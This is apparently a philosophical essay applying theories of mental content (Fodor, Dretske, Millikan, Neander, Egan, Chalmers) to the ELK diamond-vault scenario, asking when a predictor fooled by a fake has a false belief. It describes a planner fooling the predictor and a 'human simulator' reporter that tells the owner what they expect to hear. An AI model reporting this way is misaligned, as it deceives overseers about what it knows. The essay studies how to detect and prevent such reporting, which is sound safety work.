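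Fodor needs a dependence that holds at a single time, and a fake already in the vault would still glitter whatever happened to diamonds. A defender might reply that forgers copy diamonds, so the fakes would have been cloudy if diamonds had been. That is correct about where fakes come from, but it doesn't establish the dependence Fodor needs.

Adams and Aizawa also objected that electrodes could produce almost any brain state directly, without its usual causes. This is particularly awkward for neural networks, because researchers do something similar to them whenever they copy activity from one run into another. They could put a predictor into the diamond state even if diamonds no longer had any effect on it, so the third condition fails. Fodor could limit the condition to causes that act through the predictor's inputs.

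That brings back the question of why the state is about the stone and not about the footage. As Boghossian reports, Fodor answers that almost any glimpse or whiff can make a suitably informed person think of a cow, so there is no closed list of sensations that the thought could mean. This answer works better for people than for a network that has finished training, because the set of inputs that put such a network into the diamond state is fixed. That set is closed, even though nobody could write it all out.

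Forecasts are also a problem for any account that relies on causes. The predictor considers a plan before the vault carries it out, so the diamond's later position can't cause the predictor's earlier state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) makes the same point about thoughts of tomorrow. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* contrasts theories on which a state's function is to be caused by something with theories on which its function is to covary with it. Covariation suits forecasts better, because the plan can influence both the predictor's state and what later happens to the diamond.

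### What training selected the state to do

Cummins describes a case in which the purpose of training determines what a state is about when its causes do not. A tribe needs a mouse for a potion, but mice are very rare, so the children practise on shrews. One child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse. Shrews trigger the state she has learned to use, but Cummins takes that state to be about mice because the purpose of the training is to catch a mouse.

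For Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This leaves room for error because a thing can fail to perform its function, as in his example of a doorbell rung by a faulty wire. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death, which looks like a natural mistake.

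Dretske noticed, however, that the magnets' function can be described in more than one way. They have failed if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, since the bacteria find low oxygen by following the field.

Dretske proposed in 1986 that learning could remove the ambiguity. If a creature can always learn new signs of a condition, there is no fixed list of signs that its state could represent instead of the condition itself. So if the predictor could keep learning new ways to recognise a diamond, such as by its glitter, its weight or the behaviour of the guards, that would be a reason to say that its state is about the diamond. Philosophers disagree about whether the proposal works. It also doesn't remove the ambiguity between a diamond and a perfect fake, which provides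 all the same signs.

Ruth Millikan puts more weight on how the user of a signal benefits from it. A beaver that senses danger splashes its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. To find out what the splash means, Millikan asks what had to be true for diving to help beavers survive in the past. There had to be danger, so the splash means danger. It can keep that meaning even if most splashes are false alarms, as long as there were enough real dangers in the past to explain why beavers still respond. A meaning fixed this way doesn't change when a planner finds 300 fakes.

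*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John Wentworth and Steve Petersen, applies the idea to neural networks, with training in place of evolution. Petersen explains that the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because pumping explains why creatures with hearts survived. Wentworth then supposes that training has optimised a pattern of activity to occur exactly when horses are present. That pattern would represent horses even if a cow at night sometimes set it off. To interpret a network, researchers would have to study what training selected for as well as what the finished network does. Wentworth doesn't necessarily think this approach is right, but he values it because it at least deals with error.

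Others have made the same substitution. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) says that a setting of a language model's weights gets its function from its role in reducing the training loss. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, draw on Nicholas Shea's view that functions can arise through learning and feedback as well as evolution. They discuss Swampman, an exact copy of a person, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. On Shea's view, Swampman's inner states have no settled content at first but can acquire it as he learns from success and failure.

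One reader of the Wentworth and Petersen dialogue doubts that training acts on single parts of a network at all. A network could recognise objects perfectly well with parts that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine", given enough of them in the right arrangement. Training does reach individual connections. At each step it works out how a small change in a weight *w* would affect the loss *L*, and adjusts the weight by

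Δw = −η ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. But the loss belongs to the whole network, and nothing in the formula requires any part to match a human concept. It is therefore an assumption that the diamond state has a function of its own, and that people have a word for what it tracks.

### A vault with a jeweller and a vault without

If we grant that assumption, we can ask what function training would give the state. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all 10 fakes are perfect and that the 1,000 runs are the training set.

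In one vault, no training video shows a consequence that distinguishes a fake from a diamond. Either one sits on its pedestal and glitters. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to what the camera then showed. When the predictor is in the diamond state, it gives a glittering stone a probability of 0.99, and the camera shows one, so the loss is 0.01 in each of the 910 runs. The input footage and the correct forecast are the same for a fake as for a diamond, so training makes the same adjustment after either. "The state indicates a diamond" and "the state indicates a diamond or a fake" explain the low loss equally well, so we can't use the state's function to decide between them.

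A defender who points out that 900 of those 910 adjustments followed a diamond is returning to the most-probable-cause account, with the count restricted to training. This defense also fails to meet the requirement, from Christiano and colleagues' list, that the correlation with the fact in question should itself lower the loss. In this vault, a correlation with diamonds lowers the loss no further than a correlation with diamonds and fakes together.

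Boghossian complains that facts about function "go soft" exactly where the disjunction problem arises, and he is right about this vault, where it isn't even clear that the state has any function to do with stones. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) presents a view, following Shea, on which behaviour succeeds if it has the kind of outcome that reinforced such behaviour in the past. For this predictor, that outcome is an accurate forecast of the video. The forecast is accurate in the fooled runs too, so on this view the predictor's behaviour succeeds in them.

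Language models raise the same issue. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses an argument by Coelho Mollo and Millière that a model trained only to predict missing words doesn't seem connected to the world in the right way to have functions concerning it. They suggest that later training to make the model's output agree with the facts could provide such a function. A predictor would need something similar to have functions concerning the world.

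The other vault provides it. Each training video now continues until a jeweller puts whatever stone is there into a tester. A lamp turns green for a diamond and red for anything else, and the predictor has to forecast its colour. The fakes look the same as diamonds until the test, so the predictor is in the same state in all 910 runs and can give only one probability, p, that the lamp will turn green. Training reduces the total loss

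−900 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = 900/910, or 0.989. The loss is then 0.011 after each diamond and 4.5 after each fake. Over all 910 runs it adds up to 55, and the 10 fakes are responsible for 45 of that. A predictor that could enter the state only for diamonds would have no loss on the lamp at all.

Training now treats the fakes differently. Measured in log odds, each fake pushes the forecast towards red 90 times as hard as each diamond pushes it towards green. There are 90 times as many diamonds, so the pushes balance when the forecast for green is 0.989. The predictor still can't tell the stones apart, but there is good reason to say that its state has the function of indicating a diamond and fails to do so in the 10 fooled runs. If so, answering "diamond" in those runs faithfully reports a false belief.

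The case is harder if thieves begin to use fakes only after training has ended. The training videos show the jeweller, but the lamp always turns green, so "diamond" and "a diamond or a fake" again get the same loss. Another reader of the dialogue raises this difficulty by supposing that none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night. Evolution then never selected against mistaking a cow at night for a horse, so it is unclear on what grounds the response is a malfunction.

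The best reply is that the state lowered the loss by helping the predictor forecast a green lamp, and the lamp turned green because the stone was a diamond. A fake would have turned it red. So diamonds, not fakes, explain the state's success, although the loss figures alone don't show this. Like Fodor's theory, this reply relies on what would have happened in other circumstances, but an engineer can check this particular claim by putting a fake into the tester.

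The same reply answers Fodor's objection to one of Dretske's earlier theories. On that theory, a teacher trains a learner to use a symbol for dogs, and the symbol's meaning is fixed once training ends. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the objection, the learner sees a fox right after training and takes it for a dog. But a fox just before training ended would have had the same effect, so the learner may have learned "dog or fox" all along. If only the teacher's intention rules this out, the theory has assumed the kind of meaning it was supposed to explain. In the vault with a jeweller, a fake on the last day of training would have turned the lamp red, and training would have adjusted the forecast whatever anyone intended. In the other vault, nothing would have corrected the forecast, so the objection stands.

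The reader who thought of the night cows suggests judging function by *future* selection instead. On this view, if a friend will later point out the cow's horns and the person will then stop making the mistake, the response is already a malfunction. For the vault, this would mean that the predictor is mistaken today if the owner will retrain it with a jeweller next year, and perhaps not otherwise. That is little help to an owner who wants to know now whether the predictor is mistaken.

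The state's content is also only as precise as the test. If some of the fakes in training turned the lamp green, the state's function would extend to fakes that pass the tester. This problem is less serious for a predictor with broader training, which may include videos of people cutting diamonds, weighing them or trying to scratch them. If the predictor uses one state for diamonds in all these videos, that state can have the function of indicating diamonds, even though the vault's footage never shows how they differ from these fakes. Researchers would have to find out whether it does use one state.

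### Flies and small dark moving things

Frogs catch flies by darting out their tongues at small, dark, moving things. Fodor imagines surroundings in which the small, dark, moving things are exactly the flies. The frog's detector could then equally well be for detecting flies or for detecting small, dark, moving things, so its state seems to have no definite content. When somebody rolls a pellet past, the frog is mistaken if its state means "fly" but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

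Unlike the training of the predictor in the vault without a jeweller, the history of real frogs distinguishes the real thing from the substitute, because flies fed their ancestors and pellets would not have. The flies' food value plays the same role as the lamp. Even so, philosophers who accept that function determines content disagree about what the frog's state represents. The table lists their views of the frog, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and its last column extends those views to the vault with a jeweller.

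| Philosopher | What the frog's state means | Is the frog wrong about a pellet? | Is the predictor wrong about a perfect fake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes | Yes |
| Martínez | A fly | Yes | Yes |
| Bergman | Nothing more definite than a range of these | No definite answer | No definite answer |

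Karen Neander makes the argument that most threatens the jeweller's test, which is that evolution can't select a system for a sensitivity it never had. A frog's eye doesn't react to how nourishing a thing is, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. Likewise, the predictor has never been able to react to the difference between a diamond and a perfect fake, so training can't have selected it for that. On this view the diamond state means something like "a stone that looks like a diamond", which is true in all the fooled runs. The heavy fakes don't change this as long as the predictor ignores their extra weight. Neander does allow for some errors, but not the ones that worry the owner. A frog with brain damage may snap at an experimenter's hand, and a fault in the predictor's hardware might produce the diamond state when the pedestal is empty.

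Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu supports Neander's side. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill towards the red sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Evolution favoured the state only because there are no snorf where it leads the kimu, so on Millikan's view the state means that there are no snorf in that direction. Yet if someone planted a red flag among a pack of snorf, the kimu would eagerly go to it. Pietroski thinks it far more natural to say that they are looking for red. By the same reasoning, the predictor responds to a diamond's appearance wherever it finds it.

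Millikan accepts the odd result about the kimu and replies that we have to distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. A tortoise cannot see that something is nourishing, so without this distinction it could not represent anything as food. A camera likewise cannot detect what makes a stone a diamond. Millikan's argument is stronger than Neander's in the predictor's case, because Neander's theory is about sensory perception, whereas the diamond state is supposed to belong to the stage where the predictor infers what situation produced the picture. If that state could represent only appearances, it would be hard to see what latent knowledge there was to elicit.

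Millikan's answer still depends on history, which a reporter can't read from the predictor's current state. An owner who buys a predictor without its training videos may not be able to tell whether it is mistaken in the fooled runs or merely has a less specific belief. *Teleosemantics!*, a blog post defending the view that meaning comes from optimisation, suggests that people who want to elicit latent knowledge may care most about raw informational content instead. The owner wouldn't need the old videos to identify that content, but the predictor would then have no false belief to report.

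Further training might also change a state's function. Emus descend from birds that flew, but their wings no longer have the function of flight, so some philosophers determine function by recent selection only. Suppose the owner dismisses the jeweller and keeps training the predictor on camera footage, while the planner's fakes account for 300 of every 400 occurrences of the diamond state. On a theory of recent selection, the state could gradually lose the function of indicating diamonds. The predictor would then no longer be wrong about the fakes, even though it had not become any better at recognising them.

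## Can later use or interpretation make a state false?

An owner who has lost the training videos can't find out what training selected the diamond state to do, but can still see what the predictor does once it is in that state. Several accounts of error start from this behavior.

### What a torch would show

A comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the dialogue between Wentworth and Petersen, rejects the appeal to function. The commenter thinks only predictions can be right or wrong, because a concept is just a label. On this view, someone who takes a cow for a horse at night is mistaken if and only if this leads to bad predictions, for example about what a torch would reveal. If they confidently expect a horse and the torch shows a cow, they were wrong. But if they think brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, "a horse or a cow at night" may accurately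 describe what their state means.

This view doesn't depend on history, which the commenter counts in its favour. People can mistake a comet for a star even if the difference never mattered to their ancestors' survival. An owner could apply the same test to a second-hand predictor.

In the vault without a jeweller, however, the predictor's forecasts are accurate even in the fooled runs. If only the forecasts it actually makes count, the predictor is not mistaken in any of those runs.

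But perhaps nobody will carry out the torch test. The predictor takes a plan as input, so the owner can ask it about the same plan with one more step at the end, in which a mechanical arm draws a hard point across the stone. Suppose the point marks the fake but would not mark a diamond, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.98 that the stone will be unmarked. In a fooled run that forecast is badly wrong, even though the forecast for the original plan was right.

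So conditional predictions can again make the diamond state count as an error, provided that the state causes them. It might not, since a predictor that has never seen anything scratched might expect no mark on any stone, even a lump of glass. Researchers could test this by replacing the diamond state with the predictor's state when it recognises a fake. If the predictor then expects a mark, its forecast depends on what it takes the stone to be.

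What counts as a *bad* prediction is less clear. As with the jeweller's lamp, a predictor that can't tell the stones apart does best to give "no mark" a probability of 0.989, which is badly wrong for each fake but matches the overall frequencies. Suppose the better forgers arrive, so that fakes account for 410 of the 910 stones. A predictor retrained on these runs would give "no mark" a probability of only 0.55, and the commenter would probably say that its state now means "a diamond or a fake". Without retraining, the predictor would still give 0.989 and would be plainly wrong. The view handles these two cases well, but it doesn't specify exactly when a cautious description becomes a mistaken belief.

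The choice of tests matters even more, because it partly determines what the state is about. Suppose the thief replaces the diamond with another real diamond of the same size and cut. No test on the stone would reveal the theft, but a camera in the thief's bag would. The predictor is wrong if we count that camera, but right if we count only tests on the stone.

Another commenter suggests that a representation can be right in some respects and wrong in others. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse is still right that something is standing there and that it looks like a horse. In a fooled run, the predictor is similarly right about where the stone is and how it looks, but wrong about how it would respond to scratching. A reporter could tell the owner more by passing on these forecasts separately than by saying only "diamond".

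In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski objects to treating correct prediction as the whole of truth. Demski calls this view solipsistic because it covers only what a system will observe, leaving out other people and external objects. The view also makes it hard to understand how the predictor's beliefs could be translated into the owner's. The predictor has a camera and the owner has a set of scales, so neither one's expectations about its own instrument are directly expectations about the other's. The translation is easy to explain if both are talking about the same stone, but the prediction view was supposed to do without that assumption.

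### Making sense of the whole system

One wrong forecast may come from a small part of the predictor. According to a further comment on the dialogue, a detector can misfire in one layer of a network while later layers correct the error. If the diamond state activates for a fake that is two grams too heavy, but a later layer uses the extra weight to forecast a scratch, it would be odd to say that the whole predictor is fooled.

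Some philosophers start from the whole system. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the programme of "radical interpretation", which Donald Davidson named in 1973. In David Lewis's version, published the next year, an interpreter must work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, using only the facts about Karl as a physical system. Lewis's interpreter may also look inside Karl's head, while Davidson's may use only behaviour. Daniel Dennett's later "intentional stance" belongs to the same broadly behaviourist tradition as Davidson's approach.

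An interpreter needs a rule for choosing between interpretations, and Davidson's was a principle of charity. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that, on his view, we can't make sense of a subject's beliefs unless we start by assuming that most of them are true. This still allows for isolated errors against a background of true beliefs.

Applying charity to one state at a time brings back the disjunction problem. An interpreter who simply counted truths would read the state as "a diamond or a convincing fake" rather than "a diamond", because the first reading is true in more cases.

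The rest of the predictor's behaviour can favour the reading "a diamond". Suppose that in a fooled run it also expects the stone to resist scratching, the jeweller's lamp to turn green and the jeweller to offer the full price. One false belief, that the stone is a diamond, explains all these bad forecasts. An interpreter who prefers the disjunctive reading has to attribute other false beliefs to the predictor, perhaps that convincing fakes resist scratching and sell for the price of diamonds. The interpreter could instead say that the predictor thinks fakes are too rare to matter, but then the predictor is nearly certain that the stone is a diamond, which the disjunctive reading was meant to avoid.

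This argument needs a predictor with varied behaviour. If it forecasts only the vault's ordinary footage, the beliefs "there is a diamond" and "there is something that looks like a diamond" explain everything it does equally well. The planner doesn't help decide between them, because it chooses plans by the video. According to a classic principle that Chalmers gives, a system wants something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. By that principle, the vault's AI may simply want attractive footage, which it gets even in a fooled run.

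Lewis's version of charity allows more mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein report that it attributes to Karl the errors the interpreter would or should have made with Karl's evidence and training. Anyone with only the vault's footage would mistake a perfect fake for the diamond, so Lewis's interpreter can say that the predictor does too. With the heavy fakes, the evidence includes the sensor reading, which an alert person might have noticed. But someone with the predictor's training might never have learned that two grams mattered.

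### An interpreter who has only the video

These arguments assume an interpreter who knows what is in the vault. Demski thinks the usual picture makes the interpreter too powerful. An interpreter who could see reality directly would have to see it in some form, so the theory of meaning would depend on assumptions about what reality is made of. Demski prefers to imagine an ordinary agent, Alice, trying to judge which of Bob's beliefs are true. Alice can compare Bob's beliefs only with her own, not with reality. When she judges that Bob is right, she means that she agrees with him, and she may be wrong.

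If the owner is Alice and has seen only the video, the verdicts on the predictor change in the runs that matter most.

| What happens | Runs | Predictor's view | Verdict of someone who knows the facts | Verdict of someone who has only the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays | 900 | diamond | right | right |
| Theft in full view | 60 | no diamond | right | right |
| Hidden theft that the predictor recognises | 30 | no diamond | right | wrong |
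| Swap for a fake that fools the predictor | 10 | diamond | wrong | right |

This owner finds fault with the predictor in exactly the 30 runs where it could have helped, and is satisfied in the 10 where the predictor is fooled. Interpreting the predictor charitably then makes things worse, because the human simulator gives the interpretation on which the predictor agrees with this owner most often.

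Demski suggests that Alice and Bob translate their beliefs into a shared language that doesn't depend on either one's point of view, as people do when they say "west" instead of "left". Alice can then check whether the translations match. The reporter would translate the predictor's beliefs into the language people share. Demski admits that this doesn't yet explain what makes a translation good, or explain objective truth independent of any agent. So a limited interpreter needs some questions on which their own view is trustworthy, and some evidence from inside the predictor.

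### A log of beliefs

The second of these is easier to get for AI systems, because researchers can read almost all of a network's weights and activity. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", in which one system records another's beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence over time. In the vault, an entry might record a confidence of 0.98 that the diamond will stay on its pedestal. Such a log would be close to what the direct translator is supposed to provide.

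Chalmers notes that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for any *q*. In this weak sense, a predictor that believes there is a diamond in the vault also believes that there is a diamond or a fake. In a run where a fake fools the predictor, the log should contain this true disjunction on either reading. The two sides of the disjunction problem disagree about whether the log should also contain the stronger, false belief that there is a diamond.

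A logger needs a theory of content to determine whether later use or interpretation can make a state false. Chalmers says that most such theories rely on two kinds of principle. Under an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which for some theories are the conditions of training. Under a use principle, it represents the target of the later processing and behaviour it drives. Information principles work better for perception, and use principles work better for abstract concepts. Theories increasingly combine the two, but no complete theory exists yet.

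Chalmers treats the possibility of error as a test that a theory of content must pass, and doubts that it helps determine what a particular state means. Landau and Keren similarly require any theory of representation to deal with the disjunction problem. This requirement rules out the theory that a state means whatever causes it. But it can't show that the predictor is mistaken about a particular fake, since a theory could allow errors elsewhere and still count the fake as part of the state's content.

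Chalmers also considers the objection that current AI systems are too unreliable to have beliefs. He replies that a stable wrong answer suggests a false belief, while answers that change with the wording suggest that the system has no definite belief. By this standard, a predictor that expected an unmarked stone no matter how the owner described the scratch test would be a good candidate for having a false belief.

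Another problem is that many philosophers think content depends on a system's surroundings, as in the example of water and XYZ. Chalmers suggests that a log could often avoid this problem, without losing much explanatory power, by using a description that depends less on the surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". In the vault example, such a description could leave out what the owner needs to know. If the log replaces "diamond" with "the glittering stone on the pedestal", the entry is true of a fake. If the predictor also associates diamonds with hardness and the description includes it, the entry is false again.

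### Does a demand for accuracy leave room for error?

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four requirements for a state inside a language model to count as belief-like. All of them come in degrees.

- *Accuracy*: what researchers decode from the state should be mostly true on questions where they expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs should be roughly consistent, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
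- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding should work across subjects.
- *Use*: the model should use the state in the way that beliefs are used when it works out what to say.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion leaves room for false beliefs because it applies only to suitable questions. They compare this to trying to understand someone who speaks an unknown language by starting with whether there are chairs in the room and leaving monetary policy for later. The speaker can be right about the chairs and wrong about many other things. Herrmann and Levinstein say that true beliefs are only a starting point. Once researchers have a reliable way to find them, they can use it to look for systematic mistakes.

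Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate. Since people control what a model learns, they could trick it into holding reasonable but very inaccurate beliefs, like the demon Descartes imagined. A thief with a perfect fake could do the same on a smaller scale. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this standard is philosophically tenable, but it is much harder to test, and they think true beliefs better explain a model's success.

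In the vault, suppose researchers test only on the 990 runs where the predictor isn't fooled. Reading the diamond state as "diamond" gives the right answer in all 990. Reading the forecast of a diamond on video as "diamond" gives the right answer in 960, or 97 per cent, so the diamond state does better on the test. But "a diamond or a convincing fake" also fits the diamond state in all 990 runs, because none of them contains a convincing fake. If the researchers add the 10 fooled runs, "diamond" falls to 99 per cent and "a diamond or a convincing fake" stays at 100. So restricting the test allows the state to be false in the fooled runs, but the accuracy score gives no reason to think that it is.

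Herrmann and Levinstein recognize that other properties can coincide with truth on a test set, such as being both true and easy to verify online. In earlier work, they studied a decoder that seemed very accurate on simple statements. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The decoder had apparently learned a property that coincided with truth only in sentences without "not".

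Coherence can help with the disjunction. Suppose the predictor has one state for a diamond and another for a fake, and when a fake fools it, these states give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02. The predictor seems to distinguish the two possibilities and to have chosen the wrong one. A sceptic could still say that the second state means "a fake the predictor can recognise" and the first means "a diamond or any other fake". Those readings are also consistent, and Herrmann and Levinstein agree that coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs.

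Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by altering it. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably relying on that belief. They also think a state isn't worth calling a belief if it represents truth badly and its misrepresentations don't affect performance. In the vault without a jeweller, nothing the predictor does depends on whether the stone is real, which counts against calling the diamond state a belief about diamonds.

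Their approach suits language models better than it suits the vault's predictor. It looks for a tag the model uses to mark a *sentence* as true or false, and English already determines what the sentence means. If a model marks "There is a diamond in the vault" as true when the vault holds only a fake, the model is mistaken. The vault's predictor receives footage and a plan, so it has no sentence to tag. Someone would first have to pair its state with a sentence, and the two readings differ on which sentence to choose.

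### Correcting a state to see what improves

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) offers a more direct test for misrepresentation. It proposes three criteria for a pattern of activity in a network to represent a property: the activity must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform a task, and the activity must be able to misrepresent the property on a particular input.

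Harding turns each criterion into an experiment with probes, small models that researchers train to read a property from a network's activity. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activity carries information about the property. If reducing that information makes the network's output worse in the expected way, the network uses the information. To test for misrepresentation, researchers change the activity so that it indicates the true answer. If the output then improves in the expected way, the original activity misrepresented the property.

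Harding illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. Someone suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, they correct BERT's internal activity towards "noun". The explanation passes the test if BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

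The correction has to meet two conditions. Let *h* be the original activity, *a*(*h*) the altered activity, *p* the true probabilities for the property, and *g* a probe for it. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first condition is that

KL(*p* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*))) < KL(*p* ‖ *g*(*h*))

for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the way the rest of the network reads the activity. This means that the altered activity must indicate something closer to the truth. The second condition is that probes for other properties must give almost the same readings as before. Otherwise the output might improve for some unrelated reason.

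Researchers can test the predictor's state in a fooled run by correcting it from "diamond" to "fake" and checking whether the forecast improves. In the vault with a jeweller, the predictor originally gave the red light a probability of only 0.011, for a loss of 4.5. If the correction raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.1, so the original state misrepresented the stone. In the vault without a jeweller, the corrected predictor still expects a glittering stone, and its forecast does not improve. If the researchers instead give it the state it is in after an open theft, it may expect an empty pedestal, which makes the forecast worse. By this test, the state misrepresents the stone only in the vault with a jeweller.

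The test requires someone to know the true answer and choose the property. If they choose "a diamond or a convincing fake", the state is already correct when a fake fools the predictor. Harding accepts that when researchers can't alter the information about one property without altering that about another, it may be indeterminate which of them the activity represents. If the predictor has a separate state for fakes, researchers can change "diamond" to "fake" while leaving "a diamond or a fake" true. Without such a state, they may be unable to tell the two readings apart.

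The result also depends on the predictor's task, so the same predictor may misrepresent the stone when its task is to forecast the lamp but not when it is to forecast the ordinary footage. Harding stipulates the task to avoid having to settle how a network's states come to be about the world.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to this dependence on tasks because a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks. A map of Toronto explains how someone gets from the station to a shopping centre or anywhere else in the city. Yetman also denies that misrepresentation belongs among the criteria. If a map shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who stays on the highways does as well as one with a perfect map. Someone with an accurate map can still go wrong every time if they hold it the wrong way round.

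The highway map is a good reason to count a harmless error as an error. Its side streets are wrong even if the driver never leaves the highway, and Harding agrees that an incorrect representation doesn't always make performance worse. But we know the map is wrong because mapmakers' conventions determine what its lines stand for, and the diamond state has no such conventions. The closest equivalent to driving down a side street is asking the predictor for the result of a scratch test.

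### Content as a gloss

The difficulty of finding a single correct content may mean that there isn't one. Egan argues in *How to Think about Mental Content* that the contents people normally assign to a computational system's internal states are an "intentional gloss" on the theory of that system. The theory itself describes the mathematical function the system computes, how the system computes it, and the facts about its surroundings that make computing it useful. The gloss connects the theory to the ability people wanted to explain.

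For example, David Marr's theory of vision includes a filter that calculates how light intensity changes across an image. A different creature could use the same calculation for hearing. We say that the filter's output represents changes in light because we want to know how the creature sees. Egan thinks natural relations, such as causation or evolutionary function, are unlikely to determine a single content for a state, and considers it somewhat futile to try to decide whether a frog's state represents flies, food or small dark moving things.

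Egan imagines a visual mechanism that responds to edges on Earth, and an exact duplicate that responds to shadows on a planet where light behaves differently. A textbook for both planets describes the mechanism as representing "edgedows", a category that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because readers there wanted to know how they see edges. "Edgedow" is scientifically no worse than "edge", but it is less helpful to those readers. Similarly, "a diamond or a convincing fake" describes the predictor's state correctly but doesn't answer the owner's question.

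Egan still allows for misrepresentation. In poor light, the mechanism on Earth may respond to a shadow as it would to an edge. It performs its usual calculation correctly, but the calculation doesn't help the creature see what is there, so we say the mechanism has misrepresented the shadow as an edge. The mistake exists only relative to the ability we are trying to explain. Similarly, the predictor performs its usual calculation in a fooled run. It is mistaken if we are explaining how the vault keeps track of a diamond, but not if we are explaining how the predictor forecasts footage.

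In the dialogue with Wentworth, Petersen says that a full account should go further and show how a state can be wrong by the system's own standards, without relying on an interpreter. He compares a language model's false statements to an error in Wikipedia, which is an error only because of how people read it. If Egan is right, the predictor's false belief is also an error only because of how people interpret it.

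### What becomes of the direct translator

If content is a gloss, what the predictor represents about the vault depends on someone's purpose in describing the predictor, so there is no single view for the direct translator to report. In a fooled run, the owner's direct translator outputs "diamond" and is wrong about the stone. A film company that used the same predictor to generate realistic footage could have a direct translator that output "something that looks like a diamond", which would be true. Each would be faithful relative to its user's purpose, and no further fact about the predictor would make one of them the real direct translator.

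The owner's purpose determines the question, but not which states the predictor has or when they occur. So on Egan's view, the owner can still object to the human simulator because it ignores the state that occurs only in hidden thefts.

The owner's purpose can also settle whether the predictor is mistaken about a fake. Someone who wants to know whether the diamond is there has no use for a category that includes fakes, so for them "diamond" is the right interpretation of the predictor's state, and the predictor is mistaken in the 10 runs where it was fooled. That seems good enough for most practical decisions.

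Egan's method may not always let the owner say that the predictor is mistaken. The method begins with something a system does successfully, such as seeing, and assigns contents to its states to help explain the success. But the owner doesn't yet know whether the predictor tracks the diamond well. If the planner has found so many plans that fool the predictor that fakes cause most occurrences of its diamond state, there is little success left to explain. Egan says that a state whose use no longer helps with the task might get no content at all. The predictor then wouldn't count as mistaken, just when the owner most needed to know that it had been fooled. The owner could avoid this by assigning the content based on ordinary runs and keeping it when conditions change, but the owner would then be choosing how to describe the predictor rather than discovering something about it.

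The other problem is that a state's content also depends on what is easy to explain. An owner might find it simplest to read the forecast of a safe-looking room as "the diamond is safe", which is the reading the human simulator already gives. A purpose therefore has to be specific enough to rule out convenient descriptions. The question "Will this stone pass the jeweller's test after the plan is carried out?" rules them out better than "Is everything all right?" because it names a result that would prove the answer wrong.

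## Training a reporter when the predictor is wrong

Once the owner has concluded, by whatever theory, that the predictor is mistaken about a fake, the owner still has to train a reporter to report that mistaken belief. Training rewards the reporter for matching labels, the answers someone has supplied for each run. A label normally records what that person thinks happened in the vault, and nobody supplies labels for what the predictor believes. So when the predictor is wrong and the label is right, training counts a faithful report of the predictor's belief as an error.

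### A correct label for a trick that fools the predictor

Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem with labels from a human operator who stages the tricks. To show why training on such labels should penalise the human simulator, they imagine that the camera software has a hundred flaws. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and bases a plan on flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives the wrong answer, and training on the operator's label penalises it.

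Suppose an operator stages all the thefts in the 1,000 runs and labels every run correctly. The human simulator gets 40 runs wrong and the direct translator gets 10 wrong, so the translator scores better, as intended. But another reporter that got fewer than 10 wrong would score better than both, and training would select it instead.

*Split Personality Training* (2026), which describes how to train an honest persona into a language model, relies on the same kind of inside information. The model that generates the training data sees two sets of standing instructions, one biased and one unbiased, and knows which response came from which. Without this information in the labels, the trained model could do well just by simulating an outside reviewer. The operator's difficulty can arise here too, because if the trained model didn't know that its instructions had biased it, a correct label would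 reward it for reporting something it didn't believe.

### Evidence that the predictor ignores

Whether a reporter can beat the translator depends on what else is in the predictor's state. Sort the runs into groups so that the whole state is the same throughout each group, including any parts that don't affect the predictor's conclusion. A reporter that doesn't guess at random gives one answer per group, so it does best by giving the more common label. If the diamond is there in d(s) of the runs with state s and gone in g(s) of them, the lowest possible number of errors is

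E = Σₛ min(d(s), g(s)).

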